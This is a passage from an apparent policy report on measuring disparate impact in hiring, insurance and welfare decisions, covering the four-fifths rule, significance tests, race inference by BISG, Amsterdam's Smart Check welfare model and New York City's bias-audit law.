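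Watkins and colleagues describe how the formula differs from the regulation it came from. Section 4(D) describes how certain agencies will usually treat evidence about hiring, with some exceptions, whereas the formula applies to any yes-or-no decision without exception. The formula also defines the offence as failing the test, which under the regulation is only a reason to investigate.

The formula also changes which groups the analyst compares. Suppose an employer selects 120 of 300 white applicants (40%), 60 of 100 Asian applicants (60%) and 36 of 100 Black applicants (36%). The guidelines compare each group with the one that has the highest rate, here Asian applicants, so the ratio is 0.60 for Black applicants and 0.67 for white applicants, both below the 0.8 threshold. The formula compares minority applicants with the white majority, which gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.90. If the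 analyst follows the formula literally and combines all the other applicants into a single minority group, that group's selection rate is 48% and its ratio is 1.2, which no longer shows any disparity for Black applicants.

Watkins and colleagues also call the metric irrelevant to a legal finding, which is too strong. In *Teal*, Connecticut did not contest the trial court's finding that its examination had a disparate impact under the 80% rule, and the case went to the Supreme Court on that basis. A ratio of selection rates can be good evidence of disparate impact, but it is a mistake to call the ratio itself disparate impact.

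### Significance tests and *Hazelwood*

An analyst running a significance test starts by assuming that the employer treats both groups alike, and then calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. For two selection rates, the usual calculation is:

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and r is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator is the standard deviation of the gap, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance from one round of hiring to the next, so z is the gap measured in standard deviations. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen to an even-handed employer about 5% of the time.

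In the CV example, r₁ is 0.40, r₂ is 0.30 and r is 110/300, or 0.367. The standard deviation is 0.059, so z is 0.10/0.059, or 1.7. The program fails the four-fifths rule, but the gap is not statistically significant. If a second round with the same numbers of applicants gave the same results, z for the two rounds together would be 2.4, so an agency that used its power under section 4(D) to look at a longer period would find a significant gap.

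American lawyers often speak of "two or three standard deviations" instead of 1.96. The phrase comes from a footnote in a 1977 Supreme Court case about jury selection, *Castaneda v. Partida*, and the Court applied it to employment three months later in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. The federal government had accused a suburban St. Louis school district of intentionally discriminating against Black teachers. Over two school years, 15 of the 405 teachers the district hired were Black.

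The difficulty was what to compare this with. Black teachers made up 15.4% of teachers in St. Louis County and the city of St. Louis combined. The city, however, had a policy of trying to keep its teaching staff half Black, which may have drawn Black teachers away from the suburbs. Without the city, the figure was 5.7%. With a hiring rate of p, the expected number of Black hires is 405p and the standard deviation is √[405p(1 − p)]:

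| Comparison group | Expected Black hires | Standard deviation | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| County and city (15.4%) | 62 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| County only (5.7%) | 23 | 4.7 | 1.7 |

Chance was not a believable explanation if the city was included, but was quite possible if it was left out. The Court sent the case back for the trial court to choose the right comparison. The Court added that it meant only to show how much depended on the choice of labour market, not to require precise calculations of significance.

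"Two or three" is also a wide range. An even-handed employer would produce a gap of more than two standard deviations about one time in 22, but more than three only about one time in 370. The justices in *Watson* declined to say that any particular number is decisive. A significance test therefore needs a threshold too, and statisticians chose 5% by convention, much as California's panel chose 80%.

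### Where the two methods disagree

In the table below, the shortfall is how many more people the employer would have selected from the second group at the first group's rate.

| First group selected | Second group selected | Impact ratio | z | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 | 1.4 | 10 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 7.1 | 500 |

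The first employer fails the four-fifths rule badly, but its figures are almost no evidence of a real difference in treatment. Picking its eight people by lottery would produce a gap of two or more about 65% of the time. The second employer passes because it is exactly on the threshold, and its gap is not statistically significant either. The third passes comfortably, even though chance would almost never produce such a gap, and it rejected 500 people it would have selected at the other group's rate. The first employer looks the worst of the three and the third looks the best if they are judged by the ratio alone.

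Small employers can easily fail the four-fifths rule by chance. If an employer has 20 applicants from each of two groups and gives every applicant a 50% chance of being hired, one group's hiring rate will still fall below four-fifths of the other's in about 46% of hiring rounds. An agency that sued on the ratio alone would sue many employers that had treated both groups equally, which is why section 4(D) has an exception for small numbers.

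Significance tests have the opposite weakness, because with enough applicants almost any gap becomes significant. If a vendor's hiring software passed 50% of a million men and 49.85% of a million women, the difference would be statistically significant, but it is hard to see why a court should care. With few applicants, a test can miss a serious problem. If an employer's true selection rates are 50% and 40%, a test on 100 applicants from each group will find a significant difference only about three times in ten. The second employer in the table therefore cannot treat its z of 1.4 as proof that its process is fair.

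Two accepted statistical tests can also give different results on the same data. Watkins and colleagues mention the chi-squared test, which for two groups is equivalent to the z calculation above, and Fisher's exact test, which counts every possible way the selections could have been divided between the groups. Suppose an employer selects 10 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women. The chi-squared test gives a probability of 4.7%, which is significant at the usual 5% level, and Fisher's test gives 9.6%, which is not. Fisher's test is usually the safer choice for samples this small, but an expert hired by either side could find textbook support for the test that favors that side.

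### Counting the people rejected

Section 4(D) compares selection rates, and comparing rejection rates can give a very different result. Suppose a background check clears 98% of one group and 90% of another. The impact ratio is 0.90/0.98, or 0.92, which passes. But the check rejects 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, so members of the second group are five times as likely to lose the job because of it. With 1,000 people in each group, z would be 7.5.

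The rule is weakest when most people pass. If the highest group's selection rate is 98%, another group's rate can fall to 78.4% before the ratio drops below 0.8. At that point, the employer rejects members of the second group almost 11 times as often. The rule is much stricter when few people pass. Selection rates of 2% and 1.5% fail with a ratio of 0.75, although the difference is only five people in every thousand.

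The agencies recognised this problem in their 1979 answers. They imagined an employer that refused to hire anyone with an arrest record, and assumed this would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationally. The ratio of selection rates would be 0.94. They said they would still treat the policy as having an adverse impact, because the figures came from a large sample and Hispanic applicants were two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

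In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court considered the Boston police department's use of hair tests to screen officers for drugs. Over eight years, more than 99% of white officers and more than 98% of Black officers passed, an impact ratio of about 0.99. The court held that the officers who sued had still established a disparate impact because the difference was statistically significant, and it refused to let the four-fifths rule defeat their claim. The city could still defend the test as job-related. It seems right to consider disparate impact first and job-relatedness second, since a small difference in pass rates can matter a great deal to the people who fail and lose their jobs.

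### Colorado's five-point trigger

A regulator can avoid some of these problems by requiring a gap to be both large and statistically significant. Colorado's Division of Insurance proposed this in September 2023, in a draft regulation on how life insurers should test for unfair discrimination under SB 21-169. This 2021 state law forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly through their use of outside consumer data, such as credit histories, or algorithms based on such data.

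Under the draft, an insurer would compare its approval rate for white applicants with its rates for Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants. It would infer race from names and addresses, and adjust for factors such as age, sex, tobacco use and the type and size of the policy. If a gap was statistically significant and at least 5 percentage points, the insurer would have to investigate which of its data contributed to it. A similar test for premiums had a threshold of 5%. Crossing either threshold would trigger more testing, much as the federal agencies had meant the four-fifths rule to trigger scrutiny.

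Life insurers approve most applicants, so a gap in percentage points works better for them as a test than a ratio of approval rates. Approval rates of 98% and 90% pass the four-fifths rule, but the 8-point gap would trigger the second round of tests in Colorado's draft regulation. However, a 4-point gap would not trigger those tests, even if an insurer approved 99% of white applicants and 95% of Black applicants and so rejected Black applicants five times as often.

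The draft had not become binding by October 2025. That month, the division extended to car and health insurers a separate regulation on the governance of such data and models, which already applied to life insurers. That regulation requires insurers to have policies and oversight for their models, but it does not contain the 5-point trigger.

### The federal retreat of 2026

The federal government began to abandon its own threshold while Colorado was considering one. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to stop relying on disparate-impact liability as far as the law allowed. The Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

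In its opinion of 9 June 2026, the Justice Department made a constitutional argument for the policy. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from federal hiring rules in July. It kept the requirement that agencies use job-related selection methods and opened a 60-day comment period. The change took effect on 31 July but left the EEOC's version of the guidelines in place for private employers, as the law firm NT Lakis pointed out.

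The EEOC plans to rescind that version in two steps. One rule would remove the interpretive parts of the guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists the final rule for November 2026, with a planned effective date in January 2027. By October the EEOC had sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. On the agency's timetable, the guidelines would remain in force until January 2027.

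The second rule would end the duty to keep records showing how a selection procedure affects each race and sex. It is at an earlier stage than the first, because the EEOC must still publish a proposal and take comments. It could matter more, because an employer, a court or a state agency can keep using the four-fifths rule after the EEOC withdraws it, but nobody can compute the ratio without counts by race and sex. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026) notes that employers' legal basis for collecting data on applicants' race and sex has been these recordkeeping duties, together with annual reports that the EEOC also wants to abolish.

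### Do thresholds encourage racial balancing?

The government argues that the guidelines push employers to hire by race. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Office of Legal Counsel, makes the argument most fully. It says that almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, so almost every employer is at risk of a claim. Defending a requirement is slow and expensive, and an employer can avoid the risk by adjusting its results until they are equal across groups. It concludes that because the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, the government may not pressure private firms to do so.

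The Office's main example is *Ricci*. New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam and threw out the results when white candidates did better, because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that the city had broken Title VII, since it had no strong basis in evidence to think it would lose such a suit. The Office takes this to show that fear of liability can lead employers to discriminate even when they are not liable.

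The opinion does not discuss the four-fifths rule, but the argument applies especially strongly to a numerical threshold. In the CV example, the employer is two women short of a ratio of 0.8. The guidelines generally require it to study whether its program predicts job performance only if the program has an adverse impact. For a study that compares scores with later performance, the Office counts 34 "essential" items of documentation. A manager who understood these incentives might well be tempted to let two more women through, which would take almost no effort by comparison.

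Former EEOC leaders published a reply on 1 July, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They argued that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited both intentional discrimination and practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They objected that the Office relied heavily on Justice Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and passed over the majority's solution to the conflict between the two kinds of discrimination. They also said the Office had identified no evidence that the law pressures employers into race-based decisions.

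Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, was one of the signatories. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, stresses that the law forbids only unjustified disparate impact and protects every group equally. She says the law has led employers to replace arbitrary height and weight limits and unnecessary degree requirements with criteria that fit the job. In 2021 the EEOC used the law to win a settlement for women whom a trucking company had refused to hire as drivers because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already worked successfully as drivers.

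Both sides describe things that employers do. Letting two more women through because they are women is already illegal, as the New Haven case showed, but an employer can do it quietly and use the threshold to see exactly how far to go. An employer can also respond lawfully, for instance by no longer marking down career breaks or by trying a work sample instead. Neither side shows which response is more common, since the Office gives no figures on how often employers balance their results by race, and Burrows gives none on how often they improve their tests.

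The Office's remedy also goes well beyond its complaint. If the trouble is that validation costs too much, the EEOC could simplify its 34 items. If small random gaps frighten employers, it could require statistical significance before asking for a study. The Office of Legal Counsel instead proposes three limits on liability itself:

- Employers would need to show only that a practice is a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that ordinary selection methods are job-related.
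- Complainants would have to show that the specific practice caused the disparity, both when they file the claim and later in the case.
- Complainants would have to prove that another practice would have less disparate impact and work just as well, including on cost.

The second limit is close to existing law, but the first would change the result in many cases. The Office lists practices that courts should presume to be job-related, including aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements, the same requirements Duke Power used in *Griggs*. The Office answers that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court did not base its decision on that risk.

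For AI hiring tools, the first limit would matter more than any change to the threshold. The employer with the CV program could argue that gaps in employment plausibly indicate how reliable someone is, and under the Office's reading that would probably be enough. The employer would not have to check whether people with career breaks do the job less well. The former EEOC leaders warned of this in their reply, and called disparate-impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated systems at all.

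### What remains in force

The opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes, so *Griggs* and *Teal* remain good law and private plaintiffs can still sue. Rejected applicants may find it harder to win without a federal agency to investigate for them, especially if employers stop keeping the relevant records.

If the EEOC completes the rescission, employers will also lose what the National Law Review describes as a standard method, long accepted by courts, for proving that a test is job-related. They will still have to prove this in a lawsuit but will have less idea of what proof will satisfy a judge. Courts may continue to treat the guidelines' validation principles as persuasive, since these reflect decades of research and some Supreme Court precedent. They could also keep treating the four-fifths rule as persuasive, though they were never obliged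 to follow it.

State and local laws apply independently of the EEOC. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers in decisions such as hiring and promotion, whether or not anyone intended it. New York City has its own law on automated hiring tools. California, where the four-fifths rule began, defines adverse impact in its employment regulations by reference to the 1978 federal guidelines, so the rule may outlast its federal version there.

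## Obtaining group data and testing in real use

An auditor needs counts for each group to apply the four-fifths rule or a significance test, and often nobody has those counts. Few CVs state a person's race, and the organisation making the decision may be unable to ask. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that American credit-card and car-loan companies must show that they do not discriminate by race but generally may not ask applicants their race. They may ask only if answering is voluntary and they use the answer only to check their own compliance.

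### Asking people

Asking people is usually the most accurate way to learn their race or sex, but some don't answer. Suppose an employer hires 40 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. Everyone it hires states their race on a form, but half of the rejected Black applicants and a quarter of the rejected white applicants left the question blank when they applied. The employer's records therefore show hiring rates of 30 of 65 (46%) for Black applicants and 40 of 85 (47%) for white applicants, a ratio of 0.98. The hiring audits that firms publish in New York City also have gaps in their data.

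Since 1966 the EEOC has made large American employers collect some of this information. Companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, must file an annual form called the EEO-1, as Greene (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. The form counts workers by sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories. At first the EEOC told employers to judge race by eye and discouraged them from asking. Since 2005 it has preferred that workers identify themselves.

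The EEO-1 covers employees but not applicants, so nobody can compute a selection rate from it. The agency has still used the data to set enforcement priorities and inform some investigations, according to Olson and Savage (2026) in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*.

In July 2026 the commissioners voted two to one to propose abolishing the form. The EEOC (2026) proposal would also end similar reports from unions, apprenticeship programmes, state and local governments, schools and universities, and the duty to keep the underlying records. The agency argues that the reports may lead employers to correct imbalances by discriminating, much as the Office of Legal Counsel argued about disparate-impact liability. It adds that an employer whose figures look balanced may wrongly conclude that it has broken no law. Although that risk is a good reason not to treat balanced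 figures as proof of compliance, it hardly justifies ending their collection.

The agency's criticism of the racial categories is more persuasive. The first EEO-1 form didn't include people of Southeast Asian origin in any minority group, related forms in 1973 and 1974 counted them as white, and by 1978 they were classified as "Asian or Pacific Islander". Data grouped this broadly also can't show that an employer treats Koreans better than Indians.

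The EEOC would keep its power to request records when it investigates a particular complaint, and it considers such requests more reliable and better targeted. But people have to suspect discrimination before they complain, and a woman rejected by a CV-screening program can't see how it treated other applicants.

### Permission to use sensitive data in Europe

European data protection law puts data on ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation in "special categories" that organisations may process only on limited grounds. Sex and age are not among them, so a European employer can usually compare men with women but may struggle to compare ethnic groups.

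Article 10(5) of the AI Act created an exception for providers of high-risk systems who need such data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus deleted that paragraph and moved the exception to a new Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026, the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The processing must be strictly necessary, and the provider must meet six conditions:

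- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the provider documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
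- The provider's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

Article 4a also extends the exception to providers of other AI systems and to deployers, the organisations that use a system. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that deployers can cause bias too, and that systems outside the high-risk list, such as tools that score applications for permits, can exclude people from public services. But the extension expressly creates no duty to look for bias.

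The European Disability Forum objected in its *Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal would make sensitive data easier to process instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users. The EU's data protection authorities were less critical, advising in January 2026 that such processing should still have to be strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the strict necessity test, but the Forum's objection still applies to deployers, who gained permission to process this data but no matching duty.

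Even with permission to use ethnicity data, the vendor of a CV program may have no way to collect it, because it may never meet the applicants. The employer does meet them but may not know how to test the program. The fourth condition suggests that neither may give the other access to ethnicity data. If so, the employer would have to run the vendor's tests itself and send back only totals.

### Inferring race from a surname and address

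An auditor who can't ask people their race can estimate it. The usual American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on surnames with figures on where people live. The federal consumer finance regulator used BISG in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a major car lender. Colorado's draft rule would have required life insurers to infer race from names and addresses, and Meta has used inferred race to check who sees its housing ads.

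The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(q | s) × P(g | q)]

Here r is a racial group, s is a surname and g is a neighbourhood. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the group's members nationwide who live in that neighbourhood. The sum runs over every group q, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a Ms Harris applies for a loan. The figures below are invented, and there are only three groups:

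| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people called Harris | 35% | 60% | 5% |
| Group members living in her neighbourhood, per 100,000 nationwide | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Product of the two rows | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Product divided by the total of 6.2 | 68% | 29% | 3% |

1. From her surname alone, Ms Harris is more likely to be white than Black.
2. A Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in her neighbourhood, so the calculation gives more weight to the possibility that she is Black.
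3. Dividing each product by the total gives a 68% probability that she is Black.

If she moved to a neighbourhood where the middle row read 3, 6 and 4, the probability would fall to 22%.

Real versions use more groups. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024), a paper on measuring bias at LinkedIn, uses six: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander, Native American and multiracial. It notes that BISG performs worse for younger people, possibly because the census data are old. The method also assumes that, within a racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. That assumption would fail if, for example, people with Vietnamese and Indian surnames lived in different neighbourhoods, since the census figures treat both as Asian.

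The auditor then has to turn probabilities into group figures. One way is to give each person a single label, so Ms Harris counts as Black. *Fairness Under Unawareness* proposes a weighted estimate instead, in which she counts as 0.68 of a Black applicant and 0.29 of a white one.

### Errors that hide a gap

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and the employer selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 0.67. A quarter of the labels in each group are wrong, entirely at random:

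| | Recorded as A | Recorded as B |
|---|---|---|
| Really in A | 750, of whom 450 selected | 250, of whom 150 selected |
| Really in B | 250, of whom 100 selected | 750, of whom 300 selected |
| Recorded selection rate | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |

The recorded ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. Each recorded group includes people who belong to the other, which brings the two recorded rates closer together. If the groups are equal in size and a share e of labels is wrong at random, the recorded gap is (1 − 2e) times the true gap, so the 20-point gap here becomes 10 points. This employer would have passed with any error rate above about 22%. With 100 applicants in each group, the wrong labels would also reduce the z-score in a significance test from 2.8 to 1.4.

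The effect is worse when one group is a small minority. If there were 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, then with the same error rate, 225 members of A and only 75 members of B would be labelled "B". The recorded rates would be 59% and 55%, a ratio of 0.93.

An auditor who knew the error rate could calculate the true gap from the measured one, but only if the errors were random. Errors in inferred race usually aren't random, because the address that helps predict race may also help predict the outcome.

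### Errors that exaggerate a gap

An example by Chen and colleagues shows how this can exaggerate a gap. A richer neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and a poorer one has 30 from A and 70 from B. A lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one. It therefore approves 70% of A and 30% of B, a true gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who gives everyone the more likely label for their neighbourhood would record all the richer applicants as A and all the poorer ones as B, and would estimate a gap of 100 points. Three in ten labels are wrong, slightly more than in the hiring example, but here the errors exaggerate the gap because every member of B who got a loan is counted as A.

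The weighted estimate gives the correct answer of 40 points for this lender, which treats neighbours alike. It does less well if the lender also favours group A within each neighbourhood. Suppose another lender approves 80% of A and 60% of B in the richer neighbourhood, and 40% of A and 20% of B in the poorer one:

| | True gap | Estimate from single labels | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
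| Treats neighbours alike | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favours A among neighbours | 36 points | 48 points | 19 points |

The weighted estimate understates the second lender's gap by almost half, because it gives neighbours the same weights whatever their race. It can therefore hide the clearest kind of discrimination, in which a lender treats people from the same neighbourhood differently because of race. On public mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that their weighted estimate tended to understate the gap. Assigning each person a single race label generally overstated it, by an amount that depended heavily on how certain the auditor had to be before assigning the label.

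Better arithmetic can't fully solve this. The second lender approves 74% of applicants in the richer neighbourhood and 26% in the poorer one. Another lender could have the same neighbourhood rates but approve both groups equally often within each neighbourhood. Its true gap would be only 19 points, and an auditor who knew only addresses and outcomes could not tell the two lenders apart. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) proves more generally that proxies alone are usually not enough to determine the true disparity.

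An auditor can learn more by also assuming, as *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) does, that surnames have no connection with the outcome once race, location and other recorded facts are taken into account. The assumption is plausible for a program that never sees names, but much less so for a recruiter who reads them on CVs. Where possible, an auditor should ask a sample of people their race and use the answers to check the estimates.

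### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had much better group data than most auditors. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The city's records let it compare applicants by sex, age, nationality and other characteristics.

Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong. Amsterdam wanted fewer investigations and a higher success rate. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

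Smart Check scored each application on 15 inputs, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and the model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, says an employee checked each flagged application before any full investigation.

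The Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop some inputs, such as age. In March 2022, it still asked the city to abandon the project, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

To test for bias, the city had to choose a fairness metric. The methodology in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

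| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the false positive share (second row) because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The first three rows show that the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, but the last shows that a flag was more often wrong for Dutch applicants.

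The false positive share is a reasonable choice, but it differs from the false positive rate in the third row. The table's figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were worth investigating. If the city had met its target by bringing the false positive share to 15% in both groups, Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would still have had a 28% chance of being flagged, compared with 37% for non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate.

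### The correction

The city first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do before adopting a model, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

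The data team responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases count for more than others. *fairmodels* (2021) describes the standard method, which gives each combination of group and outcome a weight equal to the share of the data it would have if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by its actual share. Suppose 240 of 400 past cases involving non-Western nationals were worth investigating, compared with 270 of 600 involving Western nationals. The overall rate is 51%. At that rate, 204 of the non-Western cases would have been worth investigating, so each of the 240 gets a weight of 204/240, or 0.85. Each of the 270 Western cases gets 306/270, or about 1.13. Among cases not worth investigating, the non-Western ones get weights above 1 and the Western ones get weights below 1. After weighting, both groups have a rate of 51%.

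Amsterdam's weights moved in the same directions, and on the test data they gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. This result was not guaranteed, because the standard method aims to equalise how often the model flags each group, not how often it flags them wrongly. However, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did the gap between full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often, and other applicants.

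Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model might still treat subgroups unfairly, such as women with a migration background. The city went ahead. It wrote in its Algorithm Register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model in the spring and summer of 2023. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants, reversing both biases from the first test.

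Accounts of the model's overall performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account deserves more weight because it rests on published counts for each group. But the city produced those counts itself, because data protection law stopped it from sharing applicants' records, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

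The training data help explain the extra flags. More than half of the past cases in the data were worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Suppose a model catches 70% of the applications that deserve investigation and wrongly flags 20% of the others. If half of all applications deserve investigation, 78% of the model's flags are right, but if only 7% do, that falls to 21%. Lighthouse thinks the city could have fixed the extra flags by raising the 0.56 threshold, but that the reversed bias is harder to explain.

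In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Some of the team had wanted another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on it, said that stopping meant returning to caseworkers who had their own biases. He had a point, but uncertainty about a new system is still a good reason not to use it on people who depend on welfare, and the city could have worked on its caseworkers' biases with or without the model.

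### Why the bias may have reversed

Chance could account for some of the gap. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 women, and z would be only 1.4. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, z would be 2.1, just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. Lighthouse compared applicants in eight ways, which made at least one gap more likely to arise by chance.

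The applicants may also have changed. The pilot took place more than a year after the last applications in the first test, and by then the same inputs may have indicated something different about an applicant. For example, if more Dutch students with several past addresses had applied in 2023, a model that treated many addresses as suspicious would have flagged more Dutch people, even if it had worked well on the earlier applicants.

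Another possibility is that the staff judged applications differently in the pilot. A flag counts as wrong only if somebody decides the application did not deserve investigation, and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. In the first test, experts' decisions had no consequences for anyone, but in the pilot they affected real applicants. The groups that fared worst in the pilot, women and Dutch nationals, were also the ones that caseworkers had wrongly flagged more often. This might be a coincidence, but it is a reason to suspect the staff's judgements contributed.

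Finally, the correction may not have carried over to real use. Nationality was not an input to Smart Check, so reweighting could work only by changing how the model used inputs linked to nationality. If those links were weaker in 2023, the correction could have gone too far and produced a bias against Dutch applicants. The team may also have fitted its weights too closely to the test data, a risk that grows when developers try many versions of a model. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found in simulations that reweighting can shift errors onto smaller groups in which the predicted condition is more common. Amsterdam's new errors do not fit that pattern, because they fell on Dutch nationals, who had the lower recorded rate of the predicted condition.

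A different pilot could have separated these causes. The city could have run the original and corrected models on the same applications to see what the correction did. To reduce the influence of staff bias, reviewers who did not know the applicant's score, sex or nationality could have judged the flagged applications and a random sample of the rest. The city could also have left a random sample of applications to caseworkers alone. Lighthouse notes that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two.

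Any such test needs group data after the model goes live, but Article 4a tells providers to delete sensitive data once they have corrected a bias. Amsterdam thought it had corrected the bias before the pilot began. A provider that deleted its ethnicity data then would have to collect it again to check whether the correction had lasted.

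## Requiring and enforcing a bias audit in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring tools to commission a bias audit every year. The audit compares a tool's outcomes across protected groups. The law was the first to require such audits of commercial software. Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check over doubts about its fairness, but a New York City employer with similar doubts about a hiring tool could keep using it as long as the employer published the audit figures.

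### What the law requires

The Council passed the law in November 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mainly enforces consumer law, wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing them in July 2023.

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in screening candidates. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

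The law would cover the CV program from the earlier sections, because the employer uses nothing else to decide who gets an interview. But if an employer gave the program's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight, the law would not apply, because the score would not outweigh the rating.

An employer whose tool does count has to follow these steps:

1. The employer, or the vendor, hires an independent auditor. The auditor may not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and may not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve or license auditors.
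2. The auditor obtains records of the tool's past decisions, which the rule calls historical data, along with the applicants' sex and race.
3. If the tool selects or classifies people, the auditor computes each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor computes a scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scored above the median of the whole sample.
4. The auditor computes each group's impact ratio from these rates. There are separate ratios for the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories and the 14 combinations of sex and race, so a full audit contains 23.
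5. The employer publishes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, rate and ratio for each group, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the date it began using the tool.
6. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer notifies applicants who live in the city. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

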